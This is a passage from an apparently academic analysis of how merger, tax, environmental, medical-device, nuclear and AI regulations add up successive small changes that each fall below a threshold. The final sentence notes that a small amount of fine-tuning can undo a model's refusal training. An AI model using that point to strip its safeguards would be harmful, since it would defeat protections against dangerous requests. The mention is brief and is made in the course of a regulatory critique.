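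After these acquisitions, the share values, profit margins and product prices of the buyers and their competitors rose. The competitors' gains suggest that the acquisitions weakened competition, which would let rivals raise prices too. If a merger only made the buyer more efficient, its rivals should lose business. Investors may also have bid up the rivals' shares because they expected someone to buy those companies next, but that would not explain the higher prices.

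An American case from July 2026 had some of the features these economists describe. The medical device maker Edwards Lifesciences had agreed to pay $115 million plus later payments for a subsidiary of Genesis MedTech, when the threshold was $119.5 million, and to invest $25 million in Genesis. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Healthcare Quarterly Update Q3 2026* (2026), the FTC alleged that the two arrangements were in substance one deal, and the companies agreed to a record $12 million in combined penalties, subject to court approval. The FTC could combine the payments because they came from one buyer and went to one corporate group.

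Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025), in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, instead studied deals in which manipulation was unlikely because the targets had publicly traded shares, whose value is hard to disguise. Compared with reported mergers, the unreported ones led to less spending on research and equipment, fewer patents, and more concentrated industries. If those results are right, small deals can do harm even when nobody has manipulated the price. But companies small enough to escape notification may differ from larger ones in other ways, and the comparison cannot account for all of those differences.

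### Examining the whole series

Officials who learn of a small purchase still have to decide whether to assess it alone or together with the company's other purchases. The joint merger guidelines that the FTC and the Justice Department published in December 2023 describe how the two agencies decide which mergers to challenge, but they don't bind judges. Under Guideline 8, if a merger is part of a series of acquisitions, the agencies may examine the whole series. They can look at the company's past deals, including ones it abandoned, and at documents that reveal its strategy.

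The guidelines' ordinary measure shows why a series of small purchases needs to be judged as a whole. Officials square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the squares. When companies with shares of *a* and *b* merge, the total rises by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*², which is 2*ab*. Officials presume harm if the total rises by more than 100 and either the new total is above 1,800 or the merged company has more than 30% of the market. If a buyer starts with 10% of a market and buys firms that each have 1%, the first purchase raises the total by only 20.

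| Buyer's share beforehand | What it buys | Rise in the total | Above 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | One firm | 20 | No |
| 30% | One firm | 60 | No |
| 50% | One firm | 100 | No |
| 10% | 41 firms, counted together | 2,460 | Yes |

The buyer can reach 51% of the market in 41 purchases without any of them triggering the presumption. Unlike the factories on the river, each purchase looks worse than the one before, because the buyer's current share includes what it has already bought. But if the targets are small enough, the rise from each purchase stays within the limit until the buyer has half the market.

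Guideline 8 lets officials use the last row. It also lets them challenge the earlier purchases, since blocking only the forty-first would leave the buyer with 50%. The guideline sets no time window or minimum number of purchases, so a company can't calculate in advance whether it has begun a series. That vagueness would be a serious fault in a rule about who must notify, but it matters less in guidance for officials who are already investigating.

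The FTC announced in February 2025, after the change of government, that the guidelines remained in effect. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, argued that rewriting them often would damage the agency's credibility. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still cites them as current.

### U.S. Anesthesia Partners

The FTC had already applied the idea in September 2023, when it sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners (USAP) and Welsh Carson, the private equity firm that created USAP in 2012. It alleged that they had bought more than a dozen anaesthesia practices in Texas, including nearly every large one, and used the resulting dominance to raise prices by tens of millions of dollars a year. It also accused USAP of making agreements with other providers that kept prices high. The claim about the purchases did not depend on whether any of them had been made without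 notification.

In May 2024 the judge dismissed Welsh Carson from the case but let the claims against USAP proceed. He reasoned that merely holding a minority stake in USAP was not a continuing violation of the law. A lawsuit brought after the purchases can therefore fail against the investor that planned them if it has since sold most of its holding. In January 2025 the FTC settled separately with Welsh Carson, limiting the firm's role in USAP and requiring it to get approval for future investments in anaesthesia.

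The FTC and USAP announced an agreement in principle in April 2026. Its terms are confidential, and the FTC has said it will return to court if USAP does not carry them out. USAP (2026) maintains that it has strong defences and will admit no fault. According to Gibbs & Bruns' *USAP Antitrust Case Update* (2026), a statement by lawyers for patients suing separately, the court paused the case on 26 May and USAP had 180 days to carry out the changes. That period ends in late November 2026. The FTC and the court must still approve any final order, and no judge has yet ruled on whether the series as a whole was illegal.

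The patients' case is set for trial in January 2028. On 30 September 2026 the judge dismissed their claims about outpatient surgery centres and kept those about hospitals, according to Koenig (2026), in *Patients' Texas Anesthesia Rollup Suit Trimmed*. A final settlement with the FTC might restore competition in Texas, but it would come at least fourteen years after the first purchase.

### The expanded notification form

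A list of a buyer's previous purchases could help officials spot a series earlier. Buyers have long had to list on the notification form their acquisitions in the same line of business over the previous five years, except very small ones. In 2024 the FTC unanimously adopted a longer form that required the same list from the company being bought. It also required descriptions of the reasons for the deal and of any competition between the two companies.

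The new form took effect on 10 February 2025. Ferguson (2025) told his staff in *Merger Guidelines* that the authorities received 394 filings for about 200 transactions in the week before, compared with the usual 35 to 50 transactions a week. Companies had evidently hurried to file under the old rules.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had already sued. On 12 February 2026 Judge Jeremy Kernodle, of a federal trial court in eastern Texas, struck down the form. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act lets the FTC require information that is "necessary and appropriate", and he held that the agency therefore had to show benefits that reasonably outweighed the costs. FBT Gibbons' *HSR Process Reversion* (2026) gives the official estimate of the added burden as 239,020 hours and $139.3 million, which is about 120 hours and $70,000 for each of 2,000 transactions. The judge found no evidence that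 the old form's shortcomings had let through illegal mergers that the new one would have stopped. He also held that the FTC had adopted the form arbitrarily, according to Milbank's *HSR "Re-Form"* (2026).

His demand for evidence was strict, since officials rarely know what they have missed. But the FTC might have met it by studying reported mergers that it had let through and checking whether prices later rose, much as Wollmann did with clinics. Wollmann's own results would not have justified the longer form, because they concern companies that filed nothing. Such companies, including the laundry buyer, would not have filled in the longer version either.

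The appeals court briefly kept the new form in force, but on 19 March it refused to suspend the ruling, and the old form returned that day, according to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Stay on Court Order Vacating New HSR Form* (2026). On 26 May the court put the appeal on hold at the FTC's request. The FTC told the court it was considering revisions and hoped to publish any proposal by the end of 2026, according to Mondaq's *HSR Update* (2026). The appeal is on hold until 31 December, so the court has not decided whether the judge was right.

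### Reaching deals below the threshold

Congress could lower the threshold, but officials would then receive notifications about thousands of harmless deals. Wollmann has suggested setting different thresholds for different industries, or having states investigate small mergers. Illinois and California have expanded notification duties for health-care deals that involve private equity. Washington and Colorado now require companies to send the state a copy of their federal form, but Mondaq's *The HSR Rollercoaster* (2026) describes this as a duty to submit the same filing, so the states learn nothing about deals too small to require a federal form.

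Another approach is to let officials call in a particular small deal. Italy, Ireland and Denmark gave their competition authorities this power between 2022 and 2024. Italy's authority, for example, can demand a notification up to six months after closing if a small deal appears to threaten competition. The European Commission tried to review small deals by accepting referrals from member states, even states that had no power to review the deals under their own law. The EU's highest court ruled against this in September 2024, in a case about the American gene-sequencing company Illumina. The ruling made national call-in powers more important.

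Companies need not notify mergers in Britain, but the Competition and Markets Authority has for years been able to investigate a deal if the companies together supply a quarter or more of some good or service, even if only in one local area. In 2022 it investigated a veterinary chain that had bought several independent practices, and the chain had to sell some of them.

A call-in power works well against a series of small purchases, because officials can ignore the first few and stop the one that matters. But they still have to hear of it, and the press often doesn't report sales of family firms. Buyers also lose certainty, since a deal that needed no approval at signing may need it three months later. The American authorities can already sue over small deals, so a call-in power would give them only a pause before closing. They can also demand information afterwards. ProMarket's *Antitrust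 Deregulation Is Undermining Innovation* (2023) notes that the FTC did this with the largest technology companies and found that five of them had made hundreds of unreported acquisitions in the 2010s.

### The defence of small purchases

Most owners of small firms eventually want to sell. A couple retiring from a laundry with no heir may find that the only serious bidder is the chain that owns the laundry in the next town. Extra scrutiny could delay the sale or scare off the bidder. The costs are also proportionally higher for small firms. The $35,000 filing fee would be nearly 2% of the price of a $2 million dental practice but less than 0.1% of the price of a $50 million laundry.

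A buyer can also profit from a roll-up without market power. Larger companies often sell for a higher multiple of their profits, because they are easier to finance and depend less on one manager. If each of the six laundries earns $10 million a year and sells for five times that, the buyer pays $300 million for a group that earns $60 million. If groups of that size sell for eight times their profits, the group is worth $480 million, even without any price increases. The buyer can also save money by sharing vans, software and purchasing across the group. So an aggressive series of purchases is weak evidence of a plan to dominate the market.

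Critics accept that these savings are possible but doubt that they reach customers. Rigney writes in *Small Practice Consolidation in the Specialty Physician Sector Harms Prices and Quality* that companies often present hospital mergers as a way to cut costs and keep struggling providers open, while research finds higher prices and no clear gains in quality. He sees a similar danger when small specialist practices consolidate, often below the threshold. The evidence from hospitals may not apply to laundries, whose customers can see the price and complain about a badly washed sheet.

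A better reply to the argument about exit is that the owner may have another buyer. Fairfield Medical Center, a rural Ohio hospital that lost more than $37 million in 2025, agreed to join OhioHealth, the state's largest health system. The deal would have been OhioHealth's fifth acquisition in about three years, according to Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026). FTC staff raised concerns and pressed Fairfield to search more widely for a buyer. Several came forward, and in September 2026 Fairfield announced a deal with Adena Health, which had no hospital in the area.

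An outside buyer may pay less than a local rival would. Part of the difference reflects real savings, such as running one set of vans instead of two, and the seller can fairly claim a share of those. The rest reflects the rival's chance to charge hotels or patients more once its competitor is gone, and the law seems to have little reason to protect that part of the price.

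## How the tests differ and where each one fails

Officials and judges in environmental, tax, banking and merger law use six kinds of fact to decide whether separate steps count as one, and most of these laws use more than one kind. For example, if one buyer acquires six laundries from six unrelated families, Europe's two-year rule treats the purchases as six separate deals because the sellers differ. Australian officials would add up the laundries' turnover because they have the same buyer and sell the same service.

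| Test | What someone must know | Who must establish it | When it applies | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, as with shares under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act | Who is really buying, building or depositing | The buyer or bank that has to file | Before a share purchase, after a cash deposit | Misses separate people whose steps add up |
| Time window, as in Europe's two-year rule | The date and size of each step | The company that has to file | Before the act | Misses anyone willing to wait, and joins unrelated deals that happen to be close together |
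| Dependence between steps, as in *Taxpayers Watchdog* | Whether anyone would have taken one step without the other | In American environmental cases, the agency decides and a challenger must show that it was unreasonable | Before the act for officials, often afterwards for judges | Misses a first step that has some value alone but far more with the next |
| Common plan, as in *King Enterprises* | What the parties intended when they took the first step | In American tax cases, usually the taxpayer | After the act | Misses plans that nobody wrote down |
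| Purpose to avoid, as in structuring | Why the person divided the whole | The government, beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal trial | After the act | Misses accumulation, and can catch people who had another reason |
| Combined effect, as in *Commission v Ireland* | The effects of all the steps together, and the baseline | Whoever writes the study, or the authority that sues | Before the act in environmental review, before or after it in merger law | Puts the burden on the last small step |

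Tests based on identity and dates work well for duties that people must meet in advance, because the company that has to file already has the facts in its records. A purpose test works badly in advance, because a company that split a purchase to avoid filing will not report that it did so. Officials have to infer purpose afterwards from emails, board papers and patterns of behaviour, and by then the harm the rule was meant to prevent, such as the loss of a marsh, may already have happened.

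If the evidence is unclear, the burden of proof can decide the case. If the evidence of a common plan is evenly balanced and the taxpayer has the burden, a court would have to join the steps in a case like *Penrod*, where the IRS wanted them joined, and separate them in a case like *McDonald's Restaurants*, where the IRS wanted them apart. Jurors who think it 70% likely that a shop owner split her deposits to avoid reports must acquit her, but she could still lose the money in a civil forfeiture case.

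### Joining too much and joining too little

Any of these tests can lead officials to join steps that are separate, such as the purchases of laundries in Perth and Sydney. It can also lead them to treat steps that belong together as separate, as the Fifth Circuit arguably did with the pipeline compressors. A test that requires a closer connection between steps usually joins fewer unrelated ones but misses more splits.

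Counting either kind of error requires knowing which steps are truly separate, and that depends on the aim of the law, as it did with the six laundries. Levinson (2002), in *Framing Transactions in Constitutional Law*, argues that judges in constitutional cases decide what counts as the transaction before they consider what a right is for, and seldom notice they have made a choice. Landowners and governments argue over the same choice when they dispute whether a restriction on land is severe enough to require compensation. As Fennell explains in *Accidents and Aggregates*, the more of the owner's property a court counts, the less burdensome the restriction looks.

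Joining steps can also make a reviewer too lenient. Fennell discusses a cricket club with no fence, whose ball flies out at a height of seven feet ten inches and hits a passer-by. An eight-foot fence would have cost $1,000 and prevented $1,200 worth of accidents. But the first six feet would have cost $800 and prevented $1,100, so the top two feet would have cost $200 to prevent only $100. A judge who considers the whole fence will conclude that the club should have built it. A judge who considers the top two feet separately will conclude that the club could have stopped at six, which would not have stopped the ball. (Fennell ends up favouring the whole fence, for reasons specific to negligence law.)

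An official who reviews steps together still needs to know what each one adds. For example, a road might have a net benefit of 300 and a spur a net loss of 100. Together they have a net benefit of 200, so the official may approve both, although the road alone would be better.

### When a crude rule costs less

How much to spend on accuracy depends on how often the question arises and what each error costs. In an invented example, officials must sort 1,000 pairs of purchases a year. In 100 of them the parties have split one deal in two, and in the other 900 the purchases are unrelated. Wrongly joining a pair causes a needless review that costs 30, and missing a split allows harm worth 200. Officials can either join every pair of purchases made within two years of each other, which costs 1 per pair to check, or investigate each pair thoroughly for 20.

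| Test | Cost of applying it | Unrelated pairs wrongly joined | Splits missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year window | 1,000 | 90, costing 2,700 | 20, costing 4,000 | 7,700 |
| Investigation of every pair | 20,000 | 9, costing 270 | 5, costing 1,000 | 21,270 |

The window produces 110 errors and investigating every pair produces 14, but the window costs just over a third as much. Investigating every pair becomes the better choice if a missed split does harm worth more than about 1,105, or if an investigation costs less than about 6.4. This helps explain why banks just add up a day's cash, while competition officials may spend months investigating a merger worth billions.

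The example favors the window by assuming that a missed split does average harm. The people who try hardest to escape review may be those with the most to hide, so the 20 missed splits could easily be the 20 most harmful.

### Published rules and vague standards

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, classifies laws by when they get their content. Legislators settle the content of a rule before people act, as with the $10,000 limit for cash. A judge settles the content of a standard afterwards, for example by deciding whether two projects were one. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for judges to apply. If a rule costs 500 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, and a standard costs 50 to write and 4 each time, the rule is cheaper overall after more than 150 uses. This would favor a rule for the cash limit, which banks apply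 every day at every branch, and a standard for schemes like Project Soy, which few companies attempt.

Kaplow distinguishes whether a law is a rule or a standard from how simple or complicated it is. For example, the Australian merger test is a complicated rule, and "a single project" is a simple standard.

He also points out that people are more likely to act as lawmakers intend if they can easily find out how a law applies to them. But they can find out just as easily what it doesn't cover. Under Europe's two-year rule, a large buyer could acquire a division with €200 million of EU turnover in January 2026 and another of the same size from the same seller in February 2028. Because the purchases are 25 months apart, the buyer does not add them together and does not have to notify either one under the main turnover test.

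Legislators can lengthen the window, but more unrelated deals will then fall inside it. Suppose two companies make unrelated deals with each other at random, on average once every five years. The chance that they made one in the previous two years is about 33%. The chance that they made one in the previous ten years is about 86%, so with a ten-year window most new deals would bring an old, unrelated one back under review.

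Under a standard, buyers can't escape simply by waiting between purchases. A judge who can join any deals that are in substance one can join purchases 25 months apart if the documents show a single plan. But the uncertainty also discourages people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a buyer would gain 8 from an unrelated second purchase, but thinks there is a 10% chance that officials will mistakenly join it to the first and fine the buyer 100. The expected fine is 10, so the buyer gives up a lawful deal. Someone who really is splitting a purchase might face a 40% chance of the same fine, but will go ahead if splitting is worth 50, because the expected fine is 40.

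Samuel Buell, a law professor at Duke University, argues in *Good Faith and Law Evasion* (2011) that broad standards inevitably cover too much, which gives officials excessive discretion and leads to undeserved sanctions. In tax, Choi (2019), in *The Substantive Canons of Tax Law*, criticises the traditional anti-abuse doctrines because judges weigh many facts about the taxpayer's case but are supposed to ignore the statute at issue. Some judges consider the statute anyway, so the results are inconsistent. *When the IRS Prefers Not to*, an article on the taxation of derivatives, accepts that clear lines almost always invite new tax planning, but concludes that this is better than leaving legitimate planners uncertain.

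### A mechanical rule with a general clause behind it

Several of these laws combine a rule and a standard. In American merger law, the general rule against avoidance supplements the 180-day count for assets. The ban on structuring likewise supplements the banks' daily count. In Europe, the Commission can treat interdependent deals as one when the two-year rule does not cover them.

The general clause is useful because people adapt to the mechanical rule. A window that misses a few unusual deals does little damage until advisers start arranging deals to fall outside it. Suppose that, in the example of the 1,000 pairs, the splitters learn to wait, so the window misses 60 of the 100 splits instead of 20. The total cost rises from 7,700 to 15,700. If officials also investigate the 100 most suspicious pairs outside the window, at 20 each, and find 45 of the 60 missed splits, the total falls to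 8,700, still far below the 21,270 cost of investigating every pair.

A buyer who waits 25 months may still have its purchases added together. But if officials use the general clause too freely, honest companies can't rely on the window either. The Hart-Scott-Rodino clause reduces this risk because it covers only devices used for the purpose of avoiding the filing duty. A company with an ordinary reason for buying a second factory on the 181st day has little to fear if it can show that reason.

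### Whether purpose is the best test

Some lawyers would rely on purpose much more widely. They argue that splitting is wrong only when it evades a duty, and that a person's purpose shows whether it does. If both premises are true, officials should join steps only when someone divided them to avoid the threshold.

Buell defends a version of this for criminal and corporate law. He thinks it is a mistake to ignore evasion when much of the harmful activity takes place at the edge of a rule. Writing one narrow rule after another is costly and, as he puts it, may leave the law a step behind. He would have courts identify evaders directly by examining their state of mind, and he argues that judges have long done something similar when they ask whether someone acted in good faith.

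The first premise explains why people blame a splitter, but not why most thresholds exist. A legislature that requires a study before anyone drains a marsh wants to protect the marsh. The clearances in the Burren destroyed limestone whether or not any farmer had the size limit in mind, and dialysis patients are no safer if the company that bought every clinic in town had never heard of the notification threshold. People can also split steps on purpose without causing the harm that the law is meant to prevent. Some of the owners whose cash the IRS seized probably meant to avoid the reports, though TIGTA's auditors seldom found signs of any other crime.

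In tax law, the second premise is too broad. The shareholders in *Cumberland* arranged their sale to avoid the company's tax, and they won. Nearly everyone who plans a large sale hopes to pay less tax, so this hope alone can't distinguish evasion from ordinary planning.

Purpose is also hard to prove. Liberty Global conceded that its first three steps had no substantial purpose apart from tax, but few people under investigation will make such a concession. A long series of steps makes proof harder still. Porat and Posner give the example of a claim with two elements, each 60% likely to be true. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is only 36%, though it is unclear how far courts reason this way. Suppose officials have to show that ten later purchases all belonged to the same plan as the first, and each is 80% likely to have done so. If these are also independent, the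 chance that all ten did is about 11%. In practice it would be higher, because a buyer who planned the second purchase probably planned the third.

Combining probabilities helps officials if they need to show only that at least one of several splits was deliberate. Porat and Posner calculate that if two independent claims are each 40% likely to be valid, there is a 64% chance that at least one is. But courts generally refuse to combine probabilities across separate claims, so officials with two such cases would lose both.

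Defenders of a purpose test can answer that a combined-effect test may penalise an innocent last step. The twelfth factory on the river discharges no more than each of the first eleven, and the third family to sell a laundry did only what the first two had done. A person knows her own reasons for acting but may be unable to find out what all her neighbours have built or sold. Under a purpose test, her legal position does not depend on what they did before her.

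This is a strong reason to require purpose before punishing anyone, but a weaker objection to a review, which implies no blame and whose cost the government can spread. It also matters little when the same person took all the earlier steps. Fennell describes a similar problem with restrictions on land. Once an American government has gone "too far", it must pay the owner for everything it has taken, not only for the part beyond the threshold. A possible reason is that a government that paid only for the excess would go too far every time, because it would gain nothing financially by holding back.

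A company making its forty-first purchase in one market is in a similar position because its own purchases brought it to the threshold, so officials can fairly judge the whole series together. The twelfth factory is different because other companies used up nearly all of the river's capacity. The government may still have to refuse the permit, since the fish would die whatever the owner intended, but it has no reason to treat the owner as an evader.

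## How rules for AI models and other engineered products count successive changes

Manufacturers keep changing products long after officials approve them. A company that sells heart monitors may update their software every month, and the owner of a nuclear plant may replace pumps and reschedule inspections for decades. Few of these companies split changes to avoid review, but changes that are each too small to need approval can still add up to a product very different from the one officials approved. A regulator therefore has to choose a baseline for judging each new change and decide whether to count the earlier ones. Medical and nuclear regulators made these choices long before legislators began to regulate AI models, which developers also update after release.

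### Software in medical devices

In the United States, most moderate-risk medical devices reach the market through an application called a 510(k). The manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale (the predicate). Once the FDA clears the device, the manufacturer needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, and for any major change to its intended use.

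The manufacturer first decides for itself whether a change reaches that threshold. The FDA gives non-binding advice on this in *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017). A change that only strengthens cybersecurity, or only restores the device to its cleared specifications, probably doesn't need a new clearance. For other changes, the manufacturer considers whether there is a serious new risk that existing safeguards don't control, whether the device needs a new safeguard against serious harm, and whether clinical performance could change significantly. If all three answers are no, the manufacturer records its reasons, tests the change and releases it. FDA inspectors can ask to see the records later.

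The manufacturer's purpose matters, but not in the same way as in the law on structuring. A company that changes a device to make it significantly safer probably needs a new clearance, because the threshold covers both good and bad effects. A company that changes a device for another reason must still check for unintended effects.

The FDA tells manufacturers to compare each changed device with the version the FDA most recently cleared. If the cumulative effect of the changes since then passes the threshold, the manufacturer should apply for a new clearance, even if the latest change is trivial. Suppose a heart monitor detects 95% of dangerous rhythms when cleared, and its manufacturer treats a fall of two percentage points as significant. If each update reduces false alarms but misses a few more dangerous rhythms, the manufacturer should apply for a new clearance once detection would fall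 to 93%.

| Version | Dangerous rhythms detected | Change from the previous version | Change from the cleared version | New clearance needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared version | 95.0% | | | |
| First update | 94.2% | −0.8 points | −0.8 points | No |
| Second update | 93.5% | −0.7 points | −1.5 points | No |
| Third update | 92.8% | −0.7 points | −2.2 points | Yes |

If a manufacturer compared each small update only with the one before, it would never have to apply for a new clearance. It must instead compare each update with the last cleared version. Because this comparison has no time window, the manufacturer also can't avoid applying by spacing its updates out.

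A manufacturer that makes several changes at once should assess each one separately and then all of them together. If only one needs a clearance, the manufacturer can release the others immediately, provided they work without it. This resembles the independent utility test for roads. An application for clearance should also describe earlier changes the manufacturer made without one, if they concern matters the first application covered. FDA staff therefore see much of the series, but only late and only if some change passes the threshold.

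It can be hard to decide what counts as one change. The FDA notes that a single changed line of code may not count as a change to the device, and that what looks like one change may be several. It also warns that routine code cleanup can alter how a device works, especially if the software has no clear internal boundaries. Because software tends to fail systematically, traditional statistics can't provide the probability of a failure. A manufacturer that can't estimate the chance of harm should therefore judge the risk by the severity of the harm alone.

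These rules depend on manufacturers counting honestly, but a stricter threshold would be expensive. The law firm Sidley (2017) recounts that the FDA tried to update its general guidance on device changes in 2011. Manufacturers objected that the new version would enormously increase the number of applications, and in 2012 Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing it.

### Chains of equivalent devices

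A new clearance also resets the count. Once the FDA clears the third update of the heart monitor, the manufacturer measures later changes from 92.8%. After four more clearances with the same loss, the monitor would detect only 84% of dangerous rhythms. FDA staff would have examined the monitor each time and could have refused clearance, but they might have accepted each small loss in exchange for fewer false alarms. In the ordinary comparison, they don't have to go back to the 95% version.

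The chain can also pass through other companies' products, because a manufacturer may choose a competitor's device as its predicate. In *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced a metal hip implant that its maker had recalled in 2010 back through a chain of equivalence claims involving 95 devices over more than five decades. Because each link was a claim of similarity to an earlier device, the design could change a great deal along the chain without anyone testing the final implant in patients before sale.

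Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2023 that more than a third of the cleared AI devices they studied descended directly from a device with no AI component. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one generation to the next. The study used clearance records rather than patient outcomes, so it does not show that any of these devices is unsafe. But a comparison with a predicate is weaker evidence of safety when the predicate worked differently or performed a different task.

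A good reason to reset the baseline is that medicine improves. A monitor cleared in 1995 may be a useless comparison for one sold today, and its maker may no longer have the test data. A regulator that resets the baseline could still prevent the slow decline in the example by setting a minimum for every version, say 92%. The third update would pass, but an update that lost a further 0.9 points would not.

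### Approving changes in advance

AI devices strain this system more because their makers often retrain them on new data. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a series of future changes along with the device, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA published its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and replaced it on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review. The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

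A predetermined change control plan has three parts, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer lists the modifications it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their effects. The assessment should cover the modifications both individually and combined. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each. Other modifications may still need a new application, as Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains.

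For example, the manufacturer of a program that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays might plan to retrain it every three months on images from new hospitals. The plan could allow a new version only if it detects at least 94% of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images. The manufacturer could release forty versions over ten years, and none could fall below 94% on that test. If the plan instead required each version to be no more than one point worse than the last, the program could decline by forty points without violating the plan. The choice of baseline matters as much with a plan as without one, but a plan lets FDA staff settle it in advance.

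A plan resembles the regional study of a river, since officials examine the whole series once and each later step relies on that examination. It avoids the problem that Justice Powell saw on the Great Plains, because a single company knows its own intentions. It works less well for a company that doesn't know what it will want to change. Such a company might want a list broad enough to cover almost anything, and the FDA would then approve changes that nobody had really assessed.

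Congress also kept changes made under a plan from adding hidden steps to a series of equivalence comparisons. A manufacturer that uses a device with a plan as its predicate must compare its own device with the version the FDA cleared or approved, not with a version since changed under the plan.

### Running totals at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, can add up changes more precisely because plant owners estimate the chance of an accident. Its main measure is core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per year that would damage the reactor's core. These numbers are tiny, so they are easier to give per million years of operation.

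*RG 1.174*, the NRC's guide to judging changes to the terms of a plant's licence, sets out three ranges of added risk. If a change adds less than 1 core-damage accident per million years, the NRC will consider it, usually without needing to know the plant's total. If the change adds between 1 and 10, the NRC will consider it only if the owner can reasonably show that the plant's total is below 100. The NRC does not normally consider a change that adds more than 10. Similar limits, each ten times lower, apply to accidents that release large amounts of radioactivity before people nearby can be protected. Owners should meet both sets of limits.

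Suppose a plant starts with a total of 85, and its owner wants to test the emergency generators less often and then inspect some pipes less often.

| Proposal | Increase | Total afterwards | How the limits treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the generators less often | 6 | 91 | The NRC can consider it, since the total stays below 100 |
| Then inspect the pipes less often | 9.5 | 100.5 | The NRC would not consider it, since the total passes 100 |
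| Or make the same change to the pipes in ten stages | 0.95 each | 100.5 after the last | The NRC can consider each stage, usually without calculating the total |

If the NRC applied only the limits, the owner could stay under them by splitting the change to the pipes. To guard against this, the owner's model of accident risk should describe the plant as it now stands, including the effects of earlier changes. The owner should also list the calculated increase from any change that it has submitted but not yet put into the model. If the figures approach the limits, the application should describe the combined effect of past changes and the trend in risk, and NRC managers review it more closely. Staff who received ten applications about the same pipes would also be able to see the whole series.

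The tracking gives officials information without setting a fixed limit on the sum of past increases. If there are signs that a plant's total is considerably above 100, the owner should look for ways to lower the risk, but a total of 100.5 would hardly qualify. The NRC deliberately leaves the boundaries between the ranges blurred, partly because the estimates are uncertain. An owner determined to go from 85 to just over 100 in steps of 0.95 would face sixteen increasingly sceptical reviews, but no rule would automatically stop the last step. The NRC thus backs a mechanical rule with a vaguer standard, as American merger law does with its 180-day count for assets.

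The NRC measures each increase from the plant's current state and judges the total against a limit that stays the same when the plant changes. There was no such limit for the heart monitor. An official who adds up the effects of factories on a river also needs both a current baseline and a fixed limit.

#### Packages of changes

Plant owners may also submit several changes together. Suppose an owner proposes to remove a backup pump, which would add 12 to the plant's risk. The NRC would not normally consider that proposal alone, but if the owner also proposes an electrical improvement that subtracts 5, the two changes together add only 7. Adding up the changes helps the owner here, just as judging the whole fence helped anyone who wanted to build its last two feet.

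The NRC allows such packages, but the owner should quantify the effect of each change that raises risk and assess these changes both separately and together. The changes in a package should normally be related, for example by affecting the same system. An owner should not offset a greater risk from fairly common events, such as a leaking tube in a steam generator, with a lower risk from rare ones, such as earthquakes. If the owner later wants to alter one part of an approved package, it should check whether the rest is still acceptable. Otherwise it could remove the pump and, two years later, undo the electrical improvement that had justified the removal.

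The NRC acknowledges that interactions between changes can be hard to model, and asks owners to track them in words if they can't quantify them. For example, an owner might remove a valve's automatic control because operators can open the valve by hand, and later reduce the number of operators on the night shift. Each decision could be reasonable by itself, but the second undermines the first by leaving fewer people to open the valve.

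#### Changes that owners approve themselves

Under 10 CFR 50.59, nuclear plant owners can make many changes without asking the NRC. One condition is that the change causes no "more than a minimal increase" in how often certain accidents or equipment failures would occur. Owners compare each change with the plant's safety report, which they update as the plant changes, so the baseline changes too.

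The NRC has been giving owners more freedom under this rule. In June 2026 it endorsed an industry method based on risk estimates as an alternative to the rule's criteria (NRC, 2026). In July it proposed, in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, to let owners use risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal. The estimates would have to come from a model that the NRC had already accepted for another purpose. The change would also have to preserve safety margins and the plant's several layers of protection, and the rule's other criteria would still apply. Comments on the proposal closed on 31 August, according to *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026).

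The proposal could improve consistency, since engineers may disagree about what "minimal" means but can check the same calculation. It also makes the running total more important. When the NRC reviews ten applications, it can notice that they belong together, but if an owner approves ten increases of 0.95 itself, nobody outside the company considers the sum beforehand. One useful safeguard in the current guide is that owners who approve their own changes must treat the limits as firm, although the NRC treats them as approximate in its own decisions. If an estimate exceeds a limit, the owner must ask the NRC.

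### California's law on frontier AI models

Legislators who wanted to regulate the most powerful AI models had no measure like core damage frequency, so they mostly relied on the amount of computing power used in training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations and is meant to prevent catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

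Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the count includes the first training run and any later training, such as fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on additional data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to build a model, then fine-tunes it in four rounds of 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> each. The total is 9.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> after the third round and 10.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> after the fourth, so the Act applies to the model only after the fourth round. The developer can't avoid the threshold by dividing the training into stages or by waiting between them. The rule adds up computing power in the same way that American merger law adds up a buyer's shares in one company.

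But the Californian count has only one threshold, whereas a buyer of shares has to notify again at each of a few higher levels. Once a model passes 10<sup>26</sup> operations, its developer could double or triple the computing power used to train it without reaching another threshold. Computing power is also a poor measure of a change's effect, since a tiny amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

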